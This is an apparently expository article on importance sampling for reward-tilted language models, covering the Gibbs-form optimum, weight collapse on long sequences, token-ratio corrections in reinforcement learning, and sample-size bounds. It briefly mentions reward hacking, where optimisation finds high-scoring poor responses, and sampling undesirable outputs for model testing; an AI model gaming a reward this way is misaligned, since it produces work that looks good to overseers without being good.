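# Importance sampling for reward-tilted language models: why it fails on long sequences and how adaptive proposals help

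## What is a reward-tilted distribution, and how does importance sampling aim at it?

A reward-tilted distribution takes the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible responses to a prompt and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, a numerical score. The reward usually comes from a second network that predicts human ratings or a program that checks whether an answer is right, but it can also score something unwanted. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) used targets of this general kind in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* to draw undesirable responses from a model, which helps with testing models for bad behaviour and training them to avoid it.

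*Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) dates the first use of importance sampling to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield. The method draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and weights each one to correct for the difference between the proposal and the distribution of interest. Since the tilted distribution can't be sampled directly, the language model itself can serve as the proposal. However, the weights are often so unequal that a few responses carry nearly all of the total weight.

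### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including a special marker that ends the response. A program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

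p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

with one factor for each of its T tokens, the end marker included. If the model gives the first token probability 0.5, the second 0.2 and the end marker 0.9, the response has probability 0.09. The same multiplication works for a response that somebody else wrote, so p(y) is easy to evaluate as well as easy to sample from. Importance sampling relies on both. Everything here depends on the prompt, and each prompt has its own tilted distribution, but the notation leaves the prompt out.

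### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose someone wants the model to earn higher rewards. Maximising reward alone works badly when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for quality, because hard optimisation turns up responses that score well and are poor (reward hacking). The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model p. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

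the average log ratio of the two probabilities when the responses come from q. It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters: KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) generally differ. The problem is then to find the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = (average reward under q) − λ KL(q ‖ p),

where λ > 0 sets the price of moving away from the base model.

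The answer takes a few lines. Define π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where the normalising constant Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log [π(y)/p(y)] + λ log Z. Substitute this for the reward in J(q). The terms in log p cancel, leaving

J(q) = λ log Z − λ KL(q ‖ π).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive. So the maximum is λ log Z, and only q = π attains it. With β = 1/λ for the tilt strength, the optimum is

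π(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and several related ones from the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) gives a Bayesian reading in which the base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence, and π is the posterior.

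By the identity for J(q), any q falls short of the optimum by exactly λ KL(q ‖ π), so reinforcement learning with a KL penalty searches for the trainable model closest to π. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) explains that training is useful even though the formula for π is already known, because the formula does not provide a way to sample from π.

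### Why the tilted distribution resists token-by-token sampling

If every response were one token long, one could compute the tilted distribution exactly by multiplying each token's probability by its exponentiated reward and dividing by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, mention this special case and know of no direct way to sample the tilted distribution exactly for longer responses. The normalizing sum Z has one term per possible response. According to Blondel and colleagues, computing it takes on the order of V^T operations for a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of T tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of only 20 tokens, Z has about 10⁹⁴ terms.

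One might hope to avoid Z by going one token at a time, as the base model does. Let s be a partial response, and let h(s) be the average of exp(β r(y)) over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. Under π, the responses that begin with s have total probability p(s) h(s) / Z. Now append a token a and divide the new total by the old one. Z cancels, and the correct next-token rule is

π(a | s) = p(a | s) × h(sa) / h(s).

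So the right probability for the next token is the base model's probability times a look-ahead factor h, which averages over every continuation to the end of the response. Zhao and colleagues call the target "non-causal" for this reason. The factors obey the recursion h(s) = Σ p(a | s) h(sa), which runs backwards from finished responses, where h is the exponentiated reward. It has to visit every partial response on the way to the beginning, where h equals Z. Blondel and colleagues prove that π always has an exact next-token form, but computing it is hard.

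The look-ahead factor can be computed when the number of possible states is small enough. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) treats a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with a reward that adds up over adjacent pairs of states. The look-ahead factor then depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, and repeated multiplication by one matrix produces all of its values. Because the corrected transition probabilities depend on the number of steps left, they vary from step to step even though the original ones do not, but they become nearly constant far from the end. In a real language model the state is the whole context, so the matrix would be too large to write down.

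### Weighting the samples

Importance sampling gives up on drawing from π and draws N responses from a proposal q. The importance weight of a response is w(y) = π(y)/q(y). Let f(y) be anything one would like to average under π, such as the length of a response or whether it contains a threat. The plain estimator is

(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) f(yᵢ).

Its expected value is exactly right, because averaging f × π/q under q cancels the q and leaves the average of f under π. But computing w requires Z. What one can compute is the unnormalised weight

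w̃(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / q(y),

which equals Z × w(y). The mean of the w̃ over the batch is itself an unbiased estimate of Z, and dividing by that estimate gives the self-normalised estimator,

Σ w̃(yᵢ) f(yᵢ) / Σ w̃(yᵢ),

from which the unknown constant has dropped out. The price is some bias in small batches. Elvira and Martino note that it goes to zero as N grows, and that both estimators converge to the true value.

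Often the user wants a single response rather than an average, so one picks a member of the batch at random, with probability proportional to its weight. When the proposal is the base model itself, p cancels and w̃ is exp(β r(y)), so the choice depends only on the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) analyses this procedure, called soft best-of-n sampling. It approaches ordinary best-of-N sampling, which keeps the response with the highest reward, as β grows, and sampling from the base model as β shrinks to zero. For a fixed β between these extremes, the KL divergence between the distribution of the chosen response and π shrinks at a rate of 1/N, with a constant that can be very large.

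The proposal can be a different model from the base model. Rowan and Khisti use small models to draft candidates for a larger one, and apply the tilt one reasoning step at a time. With a single draft model, the unnormalised weight is exp(β r(y) + log [p(y)/q(y)]), so a draft gets a large weight if it has a high reward or if the small model gives it a lower probability than the large one does. They set β = 20, following earlier work, so raising the reward by one unit multiplies the weight by e²⁰, about 485 million.

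The proposal q must give some probability to every response that has nonzero probability under π, because drawing more samples can't recover responses that q never produces. Beyond that, how well importance sampling works depends on how closely q matches π. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the ideal case, q = π, every unnormalised weight equals Z, so the weights have zero variance. When q is far from π, a single round needs a great many samples, so Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models…*, improve their proposal over several rounds instead.

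### Measuring the mismatch

KL divergence is one measure of how far the proposal is from the target, this time with the target first: KL(π ‖ q) is the average of log w over responses from π. Another is the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights under the proposal. Since the weights average to one under q,

χ²(π ‖ q) = (average of w² under q) − 1.

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, base their analysis on the expected squared weight, ρ = 1 + χ². This is also the average of w under π, and since the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, ρ ≥ exp(KL(π ‖ q)). A modest KL divergence of 10 nats therefore means ρ is above 22,000. But a few huge weights can make ρ enormous while hardly changing the KL divergence. The sample-size theorem further on addresses which of the two determines the number of samples needed.

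Both divergences are properties of the distributions, and normally nobody can compute them. The effective sample size, or ESS, comes from the batch in hand:

ESS = (Σ w̃(yᵢ))² / Σ w̃(yᵢ)².

The unknown Z cancels here too. If k responses share the weight equally and the rest have none, ESS is k, so it is 1 when one response has all the weight and N when all the weights are equal. For large N, ESS approaches N/ρ, so by this measure each draw from the proposal is worth 1/ρ of a draw from the target. This measure is approximate, and a batch with a high ESS can still give a badly wrong estimate.

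### Four responses

A toy model with four possible responses is small enough to work out in full. The proposal is the base model.

| Response | Base probability p | Exponentiated reward | Product | Target probability π | Weight w = π/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.009 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 27 |
| D | 0.001 | 1000 | 1.0 | 0.270 | 270 |

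The products add up to Z = 3.7. Response D, which the base model gives once in a thousand tries, has 27% of the target probability, more than any other response.

If we draw 100 responses from the base model, the chance that D appears is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A typical batch has 90 copies of A, nine of B and one of C. Its unnormalised weights add up to 280, so the estimate of Z is 2.8, the estimated probability of D is zero, and the ESS is 7.1. If we replace one copy of A with a D, the estimate of Z rises to 12.8, D takes 78% of the weight, and the ESS drops to 1.6. The new batch looks worse by ESS even though it includes the most probable response under the target.

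The estimate of Z is still unbiased, but it can be far off in any single batch. It averages 2.7 over batches without D and about 13.2 over batches with it, which gives an average of 3.7 over all batches. Picking one response from the batch by weight returns D about 7.6% of the time, while exact sampling would return it 27% of the time.

The expected squared weight is (0.9 × 1² + 0.09 × 10² + 0.009 × 100² + 0.001 × 1000²) / 3.7², which is about 80, and D contributes over nine tenths of it. So in the long run, 8,000 draws from the base model are about as useful as roughly 100 draws from the target. The KL divergence of the target from the base model is only 2.24 nats, whose exponential is 9.4, well below 80.

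The look-ahead factor has to account for rare continuations with high reward, as the same four responses show. Suppose A and D share their first token, while B and C begin with another. The base model gives the shared token probability 0.901, but its correct tilted probability is 1.9/3.7, or 51%. More than half of that 51% comes from D, which follows the shared token in only about one of every 900 continuations. An estimate of the factor from a few dozen continuations would most likely include only A, and would put the token's probability at about 33%.

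The difficulty depends on the proposal as well as the target. A proposal that gave each of the four responses probability 0.25 would lower ρ to 1.002, and 100 draws from it would be almost as useful as 100 draws from π. Such a proposal is easy to write down for four responses, but for 10⁹⁴ we would have to search for one.

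## Why do the weights become so unequal on long sequences?

Longer sequences make the weights more unequal when the proposal is a different model from the base model. The weight then includes a ratio of the two models' probabilities for every token, and small differences between the models compound as these ratios are multiplied together. If the base model is itself the proposal, the weight depends only on the reward, so a response of 10,000 tokens can have the same weight as a response of ten.

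### When the proposal is a different model

Besides the exponentiated reward, the unnormalised weight contains p(y)/q(y), which is a product of T token ratios:

p(y)/q(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × …

Setting β to zero makes p itself the target and isolates the effect of this product. In a simple example, the vocabulary has only two tokens, heads and tails. The proposal gives each probability 0.5 at every step, while the target gives heads 0.55. Each head then multiplies the weight by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. Under the proposal, these ratios average 1, and their squares average (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01.

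The tokens in this example are independent, so the expected squared weight of a whole response is ρ = 1.01^T, and the ESS of a large batch is a fraction 1.01^(−T) of N. That fraction is 37% at 100 tokens, about 1 in 21,000 at 1,000 tokens, and less than 1 in 10³⁴ at 8,000. Doubling the number of samples offsets the loss from only 70 more tokens.

The log of the weight is a sum over tokens, in which each head adds 0.095 and each tail subtracts 0.105. Under the proposal, the log-weight therefore falls by about 0.005 per token on average. After 1,000 tokens a typical response has a weight of about 0.007, even though the average weight is still exactly 1. Responses with 550 heads or more carry about half of the total weight because the target produces them about half the time, but fewer than one in a thousand draws from the proposal has that many heads.

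In a real model the ratios differ from token to token and depend on what came before. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the ratios at different positions are independent, the variance of the weight is

(1 + χ²₁) × (1 + χ²₂) × … × (1 + χ²_T) − 1,

where χ²_t is the average chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions at position t. Exponential growth doesn't strictly need independence. If the expected squared ratio is at least 1.01 after every possible beginning, ρ is at least 1.01^T. But the mismatch does have to keep recurring as the response gets longer.

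### When the base model is the proposal

Here the weight is exp(β r(y))/Z, which contains no token ratios. If the rewards lie in a range of width R, the largest weight is at most e^(βR) times the smallest. Since the weights average 1, ρ is then at most (e^(βR) + 2 + e^(−βR))/4. For β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 1.27, so a large batch has an effective sample size of at least 79% of its nominal size, regardless of response length.

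The guarantee is useful only when βR is small. At β = 20, the value that Rowan and Khisti used, the same formula allows ρ to be as high as 121 million. Length can also affect ρ through the reward. If a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, then under a strong tilt the correct answers share nearly all the weight, and ρ approaches one over the base model's success rate. Longer solutions then increase ρ, but only because they fail more often. For example, if a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and ρ approaches 194.

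A reward summed over tokens has no fixed bound. If each token contributes an independent amount with variance v, the log-weight has variance β²vT, and when the log-weight is roughly normal, ρ is about exp(β²vT). With β²v = 0.01, ρ is about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens, almost the same as in the coin example. Dividing the same reward by the number of tokens changes the variance to β²v/T, so the weights become more equal as responses get longer.

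The exact next-token rule for the tilted distribution expresses even this weight as a product of T token ratios, each equal to h(sa)/h(s). In the product, all the look-ahead factors cancel except the first and last, which leaves exp(β r(y))/Z. The ratios are far from independent. With a bounded reward, a token that greatly improves the prospects of a response leaves less for later tokens to add. So the length of the product does not make the weights more unequal when the fluctuations in its ratios cancel.

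### How one weight comes to dominate

Weather forecasters encountered weight collapse before language models existed. A particle filter keeps many simulated states of the atmosphere, called particles, and weights each one by the likelihood of the latest observations given that state. The forecast is the proposal, like the base model, and the likelihood is the weight, like the exponentiated reward. The log-likelihood is a sum over d observed quantities, so it behaves like a reward summed over tokens.

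Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, give a short account of what follows. Suppose the log-weights of the N samples are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their common mean cancels when the weights are normalised. The largest weight then exceeds the second largest by a factor of

exp(σ × (Z₁ − Z₂)),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two largest of N standard normal draws. Both lie near √(2 log N). At a height z in the tail, the normal density falls by a factor of about e^(−zx) over a further small distance x, so the lead of Z₁ over Z₂ is roughly exponentially distributed with mean 1/√(2 log N). That is 0.27 for a thousand samples and 0.19 for a million. The gap between the two largest log-weights therefore averages about σ/√(2 log N).

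In both the coin example and the additive reward, σ grows with the square root of the length, and for the coin it is about 0.1√T. With a thousand samples of 1,000 tokens each, the two largest log weights differ by 0.85 on average, and a gap of that size makes the largest weight about 2.3 times the second. If the samples are 100,000 tokens long instead, the average gap is 8.5, which makes the largest weight about 5,000 times the second.

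Even if the largest weight is far above the second largest, the other weights could together exceed it. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, therefore write the largest weight's share of the total as 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of all the other weights divided by the largest. In the companion paper *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) prove that the expected value of S approaches √(2 log N)/σ. For the coin at 100,000 tokens, this gives S ≈ 0.12 with a thousand samples, so one response has about 90% of the weight. With a million samples, it still has about 86%.

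The results hold under three conditions:

- The log-weight is a sum of many independent parts, none of them dominant, so that it stays close to normal even far out in the tail where the largest weights are.
- The parts keep contributing variance, so σ grows like √d.
- The number of samples is not too large. Bengtsson and colleagues' general proof requires log N to be small compared with the cube root of d. For Gaussian models, Bickel and colleagues need only (log N)(log d) to be small compared with d.

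The collapse in the Gaussian case does not happen if log N grows faster than the dimension d. To avoid collapse, N therefore has to grow exponentially with d. The next section gives the threshold in terms of KL divergence.

Bengtsson and colleagues also simulated the effect, running each setting 400 times. The largest weight moved towards 1 as they raised the dimension from 10 to 50 to 100, even though they also raised the number of samples from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000. Heavy-tailed observation noise slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it, even with 3.2 million samples in 400 dimensions.

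Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017), in *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied filters whose weights accumulate over time, much as token ratios accumulate along a response. The time it took the ESS to fall to 10 was proportional to the log of the sample size N and inversely proportional to the dimension, so for a given dimension, each doubling of N added the same amount of time.

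Zhang and colleagues tracked the ratio between a model in training and the older copy that wrote its responses, on maths problems with up to 8,000 tokens per response. At each of three points in training, the standard deviation of the log-ratio closely followed a curve proportional to the square root of the position. This supports the second condition for different-model proposals, but it doesn't show that the tails are normal, which the exact formula for S requires.

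### Why the number of possible sequences is not the cause

With independent ratios, ρ is at most exp(χ²₁ + χ²₂ + … + χ²_T), so the weights can collapse only if the total mismatch between the two models is large. Each extra token also multiplies the number of possible responses by the size of the vocabulary, but this growth alone doesn't make the weights unequal. In the coin example, the number of responses doubles with each token, yet if the proposal also gave heads probability 0.55, every weight would be 1 at any length. If the two models disagreed on the first 100 tokens and agreed on all later ones, the ESS would stay at 37% of N however long the response became.

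Bickel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for particle filters. They show that collapse depends on the effective dimension, which they define as the sum of the variances of the forecast's independent components, measured relative to the observation noise. If this sum stays finite as the number of components goes to infinity, the weights do not collapse. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum diverges, but σ grows only like √(log d) and the weights collapse far more slowly.

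The distinction has caused some confusion in the filtering literature. Surace and colleagues write that good results on certain high-dimensional problems led some researchers to conjecture that a carefully designed proposal could avoid the curse of dimensionality. Others replied that the test system was effectively low-dimensional.

### Token ratios in reinforcement learning

The product of ratios comes up constantly in reinforcement learning on language models. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To save time, training usually reuses responses that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, splits each batch into four parts and updates the model after each, so the responses in the last part come from a model that is three updates old.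 *PipelineRL* (2025) adds that the generation software and the training software can assign different probabilities to the same text even when they run the same model.

The older copy is the proposal and the current model is the target. The reward is part of the quantity being averaged, so the weight is only the product of the token ratios. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) calls the result the "curse of the horizon". A few responses dominate an update, the ESS drops, and the updates become erratic.

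Most methods therefore replace the full product with a weight that varies less but is biased. Training can tolerate this bias, because a biased update may still improve the model and the next update uses a new batch. In an estimate of Z or of an average under π, no later step corrects the bias, and more samples only make the estimate converge to the wrong value.

The table applies four choices to the same response from the coin example, with 550 heads and 450 tails.

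| What multiplies each token's contribution to the update | Value |
|---|---|
| Full-sequence ratio | 150 for every token |
| Token-level ratio | 1.1 for heads, 0.9 for tails |
| Length-normalised ratio | 1.005 for every token |
| Ratio of the response up to that token | 1.1 or 0.9 at the start, 150 at the end |

#### Token-level ratios

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It weights each token by that token's ratio alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, call this token-level correction standard practice, and one of their theorems assumes that it is unbiased. It is generally biased, because it corrects for how likely the current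 model is to choose a token given the preceding tokens, but not for how likely the model is to produce those preceding tokens.

If we write each ratio as 1 + x_t, the full product is 1, plus the sum of the x_t, plus all the products of two or more of them. Token-level weighting keeps the sum and drops the products, so *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a first-order approximation. The dropped terms include T(T − 1)/2 pairwise products, which suggests that the error grows with the square of the sequence length T.

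Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, prove a bound of this form. The expected reward and the approximation that token-level ratios optimise differ by at most

2A × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)²,

where ε_t is the largest total-variation distance between the two next-token distributions at position t, and A is the most by which one token can change the expected reward. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.0001 at each, the bound is a reassuring 0.02A. With the coin's distance of 0.05 it is 5,000A, which is no guarantee at all. Since this is a worst case, the actual bias could be much smaller.

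Zheng and colleagues raise a different objection to token-level ratios. They argue that a ratio based on a single token cannot correct a distribution and only adds noise, which builds up over long responses. The claim that it cannot correct a distribution seems too strong, since every importance weight comes from a single sample and the averaging happens across the batch. Hu and colleagues show that token ratios correct the choice of each token but not the history before it. Token ratios are noisy, though, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. In one such model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the subnetworks selected for a given response changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate.

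Hu and colleagues keep the token ratios but discard a whole response when the current model's probabilities for its tokens have moved too far, on average, from the older copy's. In one comparison, they screened either whole responses or single tokens, using the same measure and threshold. Training was still stable after 2,160 updates when they screened whole responses, but it had collapsed by update 1,237 when they screened tokens, with the training reward down from 0.18 to 0.01. Their explanation is that a token dropped from the update still remains in the history of the tokens after it.

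#### Length-normalised ratios

Zheng and colleagues' method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), takes the T-th root of the whole-sequence ratio. This root is the geometric mean of the token ratios. They explain that without it, a few different tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different limits on the ratio.

Taking the root removes nearly all of the reweighting. In the coin example, a response with 550 heads should count about 23,000 times as much as one with 500, but after taking the root it counts only 1% more. Shen and colleagues point out that the bias also depends on length. If the log-ratio averages 0.001 per token, the correct weight is 1.1 for a response of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001.

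GSPO uses the normalised ratio mostly to exclude responses. It ignores a response with a positive advantage once the ratio exceeds 1.0004, and one with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.9997. The corresponding limits for GRPO's token ratios were 1.27 and 0.8. GSPO's limits are equivalent to limits on the full ratio of 0.74 and 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and of 0.09 and 24 for one of 8,000 tokens.

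GSPO trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher for the same amount of computation, although it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens. The importance weights were probably not the reason. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the weights, keeping the exclusion rule in both, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The test was preliminary, using one model and one maths dataset, but the result is unsurprising because the weights are all within a fraction of a percent of 1.

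The limits seem to need careful tuning. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues rejected responses whose geometric-mean ratio fell outside 0.999 to 1.001, a wider band than GSPO's. This rule discarded up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

#### Partial products and damped weights

Zhang and colleagues weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Later ratios average 1 given what came before, so leaving them out reduces the variance without adding bias, as long as the advantage depends only on the response so far. In practice, they base every token's advantage on the final reward, which also depends on later tokens sampled from the older copy, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be exactly unbiased.

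The partial product still grows exponentially more variable along the response, so they clip it as well, which brings back some bias. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, clipping affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. Limits that widen with the square root of the position clipped around 5–10% of tokens throughout the response. On four sets of competition maths problems, their method averaged 51.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%. With fixed limits, the larger model scored 55.7%, so most of its lead over GSPO came from widening the limits.

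Shen and colleagues keep the full product W but pass it through a smooth function that is largest near W = 1. For responses with a positive advantage, the function is W² exp(3(1 − W)). It turns a weight of 2 into 0.2 and a weight of 10 into almost zero, so the update relies on responses that have about the same probability under both copies of the model. Exact importance sampling would give the most weight to responses that are much more probable under the current model, but here they hardly count. Even so, training stayed stable when they divided each batch into 64 successive updates. With eight updates per batch, the method averaged 70.0% on maths problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, against 59.1% for the best alternative. On an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, it only tied with the best alternative.

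Avoiding the mismatch can also help. When the current model generates its own responses, every ratio is 1 and no sample is wasted. Hu and colleagues compared one update per freshly collected batch with four successive updates on a batch four times as large, keeping the total number of responses and updates the same. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 28.5% with one update per batch and 26.8% with four, even though both runs used the same token ratios and screening.

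## How many samples are needed?

As a rule of thumb, importance sampling needs about exp(KL(π ‖ q)) samples. The rule works when most responses from the target have log-weights close to their average, and it can fail badly otherwise. The expected squared weight ρ is a more conservative estimate. It is never smaller than exp(KL(π ‖ q)) and is often many orders of magnitude larger.

### The KL threshold

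Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this number is roughly both enough and necessary. Let L = KL(π ‖ q), which is the average log-weight under the target. If N = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, the average absolute error of the plain estimator is at most

‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under π, and P is a probability under π. To see where the terms come from, set aside the responses with weights above exp(L + t/2). The others contribute a variance of at most ‖f‖² exp(L + t/2)/N = ‖f‖² e^(−t/2), and the square root of this gives the term e^(−t/4). The other term covers the responses set aside.

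If N = exp(L − t) instead, the estimator fails even for f = 1, whose average is known to be 1. The chance that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Since the weights average 1 under the proposal, each draw has probability at most 1/a of having a weight above a. A batch of exp(L − t) draws therefore contains a weight above exp(L − t/2) with probability at most e^(−t/2). If no weight is that large, the estimate uses only responses that the target hardly ever produces, and it is usually close to zero.

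The self-normalised estimator is always exact for f = 1, but it can fail for other functions. One example is the probability that a sample from the target has a log-weight below L − t/2. The true value is close to 0, yet the estimate is exactly 1 in all but a fraction e^(−t/2) of batches. When the base model is the proposal, a low log-weight means a low reward, so anyone relying on these batches would conclude that the tilted distribution never produces high-reward responses, when they make up nearly all of it.

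Both bounds become informative only when t is a few times σ, the standard deviation of the log-weight under the target. So the theorem gives the required sample size only to within a factor of e^σ, or a small power of it, above or below exp(L). When the log-weight is a sum over T independent tokens, L grows like T and σ like √T, so for long sequences the uncertainty in the logarithm of the sample size is small compared with L.

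### What the theorem gives for a reward tilt

Chatterjee and Diaconis apply the theorem to Gibbs distributions such as π. With the base model as the proposal, the log-weight is β r(y) − log Z, and averaging it under π gives

KL(π ‖ p) = β × (mean reward under π) − log Z.

The spread σ is β times the standard deviation of the reward under π.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Tilting moves the mean to βs² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Both log Z and the KL divergence equal β²s²/2, and the expected squared weight is exp(β²s²). The coins in the table below work the same way, except that the weight is a ratio of two models' probabilities, as in the earlier heads-and-tails example.

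| Proposal and target | KL in nats | exp(KL) | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rewards, s = 1, β = 4 | 8.0 | 3,000 | 8.9 million | 4.0 |
| 100 flips, fair coin to 70% heads | 8.2 | 3,700 | 2.8 million | 3.9 |
| 1,000 flips, fair coin to 55% heads | 5.0 | 150 | 21,000 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 flips, fair coin to 55% heads | 40 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10³⁴ | 8.9 |

I the normal case, 3,000 samples would not be a comfortable batch size.

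In about half of all batches of that size, no response scores above 3.5, although 69% of the target's responses do. With three million samples, the typical best reward is about 5, but 15% of the target's responses score higher. Here σ is half of L, so the KL figure is only a rough guide, and ρ is not an absurd overestimate. With 8,000 flips, the KL figure and ρ differ by 17 orders of magnitude, far more than the uncertainty, which is a factor of e^8.9, or about 7,000. Both still grow exponentially with length, and both are far too large to be practical.

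A long sequence does not always need many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths across an n × n grid that only go up or right. The proposal picks each step by a fair coin flip until the path hits the top or right edge, and the remaining steps are then forced. The target makes all paths equally likely. The two distributions differ only in how soon paths hit the edge, and exp(L) is about √(πn)/4. For paths of 2,000 steps (n = 1,000), that is about 14.

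Events that are rare under the target require more samples. Estimating the tilted probability of an event A to within a small relative error takes about exp(KL(π_A ‖ q)) samples, where π_A is the target restricted to A. This divergence equals the average log-weight within A plus log(1/π(A)). If responses in A have typical weights, an event that occurs once in a thousand tilted responses needs about a thousand times as many samples as one that almost always occurs.

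### When the log-weights are not concentrated

Suppose one response in a million is correct, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and β is 13.8, so that correct responses make up half of the tilted distribution. Each incorrect response then has a weight of 0.5, and each correct one has a weight of 500,000. The KL divergence is the average log-weight under the tilted distribution, so exp(KL) is only about 500, even though no response has a weight near 500. A batch of 500 samples has a 0.05% chance of including a correct response, so one needs about a million samples.

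Chatterjee and Diaconis give another form of this example as a case where their proposed convergence test fails. Here ρ is about 250,000, which is much closer to the number of samples needed. The four responses worked out at the start have the same problem on a smaller scale, with a KL divergence of 2.24 nats but a σ of 2.6.

### What the chi-squared criterion controls

The mean squared error of the plain estimator for f = 1 is exactly (ρ − 1)/N. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that, for any f between −1 and 1, the self-normalised estimator has a mean squared error of at most 4ρ/N. So a sample size well above ρ is always enough, whether or not the log-weights are concentrated.

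N does not always have to grow almost as fast as ρ. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that it must if the variance of the weight under the target stays below ρ², but they acknowledge that this condition can fail in high dimensions. With normal rewards, the variance is (exp(β²s²) − 1)ρ², which at β = 4 is nearly nine million times the limit.

The two criteria differ because of responses that are rare even under the target. In the normal example, the target's rewards centre on 4, but most of ρ comes from rewards near 8. Rewards above 8 occur about once in 32,000 responses from the target and about once in 10¹⁵ from the base model. Missing these responses barely affects a batch's estimate of an ordinary probability, but the expected squared error averages over all possible batches, including the rare ones in which such a response appears and makes the estimate very inaccurate.

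Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains both criteria with one argument. If N weights sum to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log N, and their chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1. Both limits are reached when one sample has all the weight. A batch of N samples therefore can't reproduce a divergence between target and proposal above these limits.

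If N is well below exp(KL), then with probability at least one half, either the total weight is too high or the estimate of the average log-weight is off. For a reward tilt, an error in the average log-weight is an error in the average reward. If N is well below ρ, the quantity that may be off is instead the average weight under the target, which is ρ. The KL divergence is therefore the first thing to check when estimating the average reward or the frequency of some behaviour. A small mean squared error for Z, or an accurate estimate of ρ, requires the larger sample size set by ρ.

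Sanz-Alonso's calculations seem to show how hard ρ is to estimate. For a normal target shifted by 3.5 standard deviations (βs = 3.5), he lists a chi-squared threshold of roughly 10,000, based on 100 million simulated draws, but the exact formula gives about 170,000. The simulation probably missed the far tail, where most of ρ comes from.

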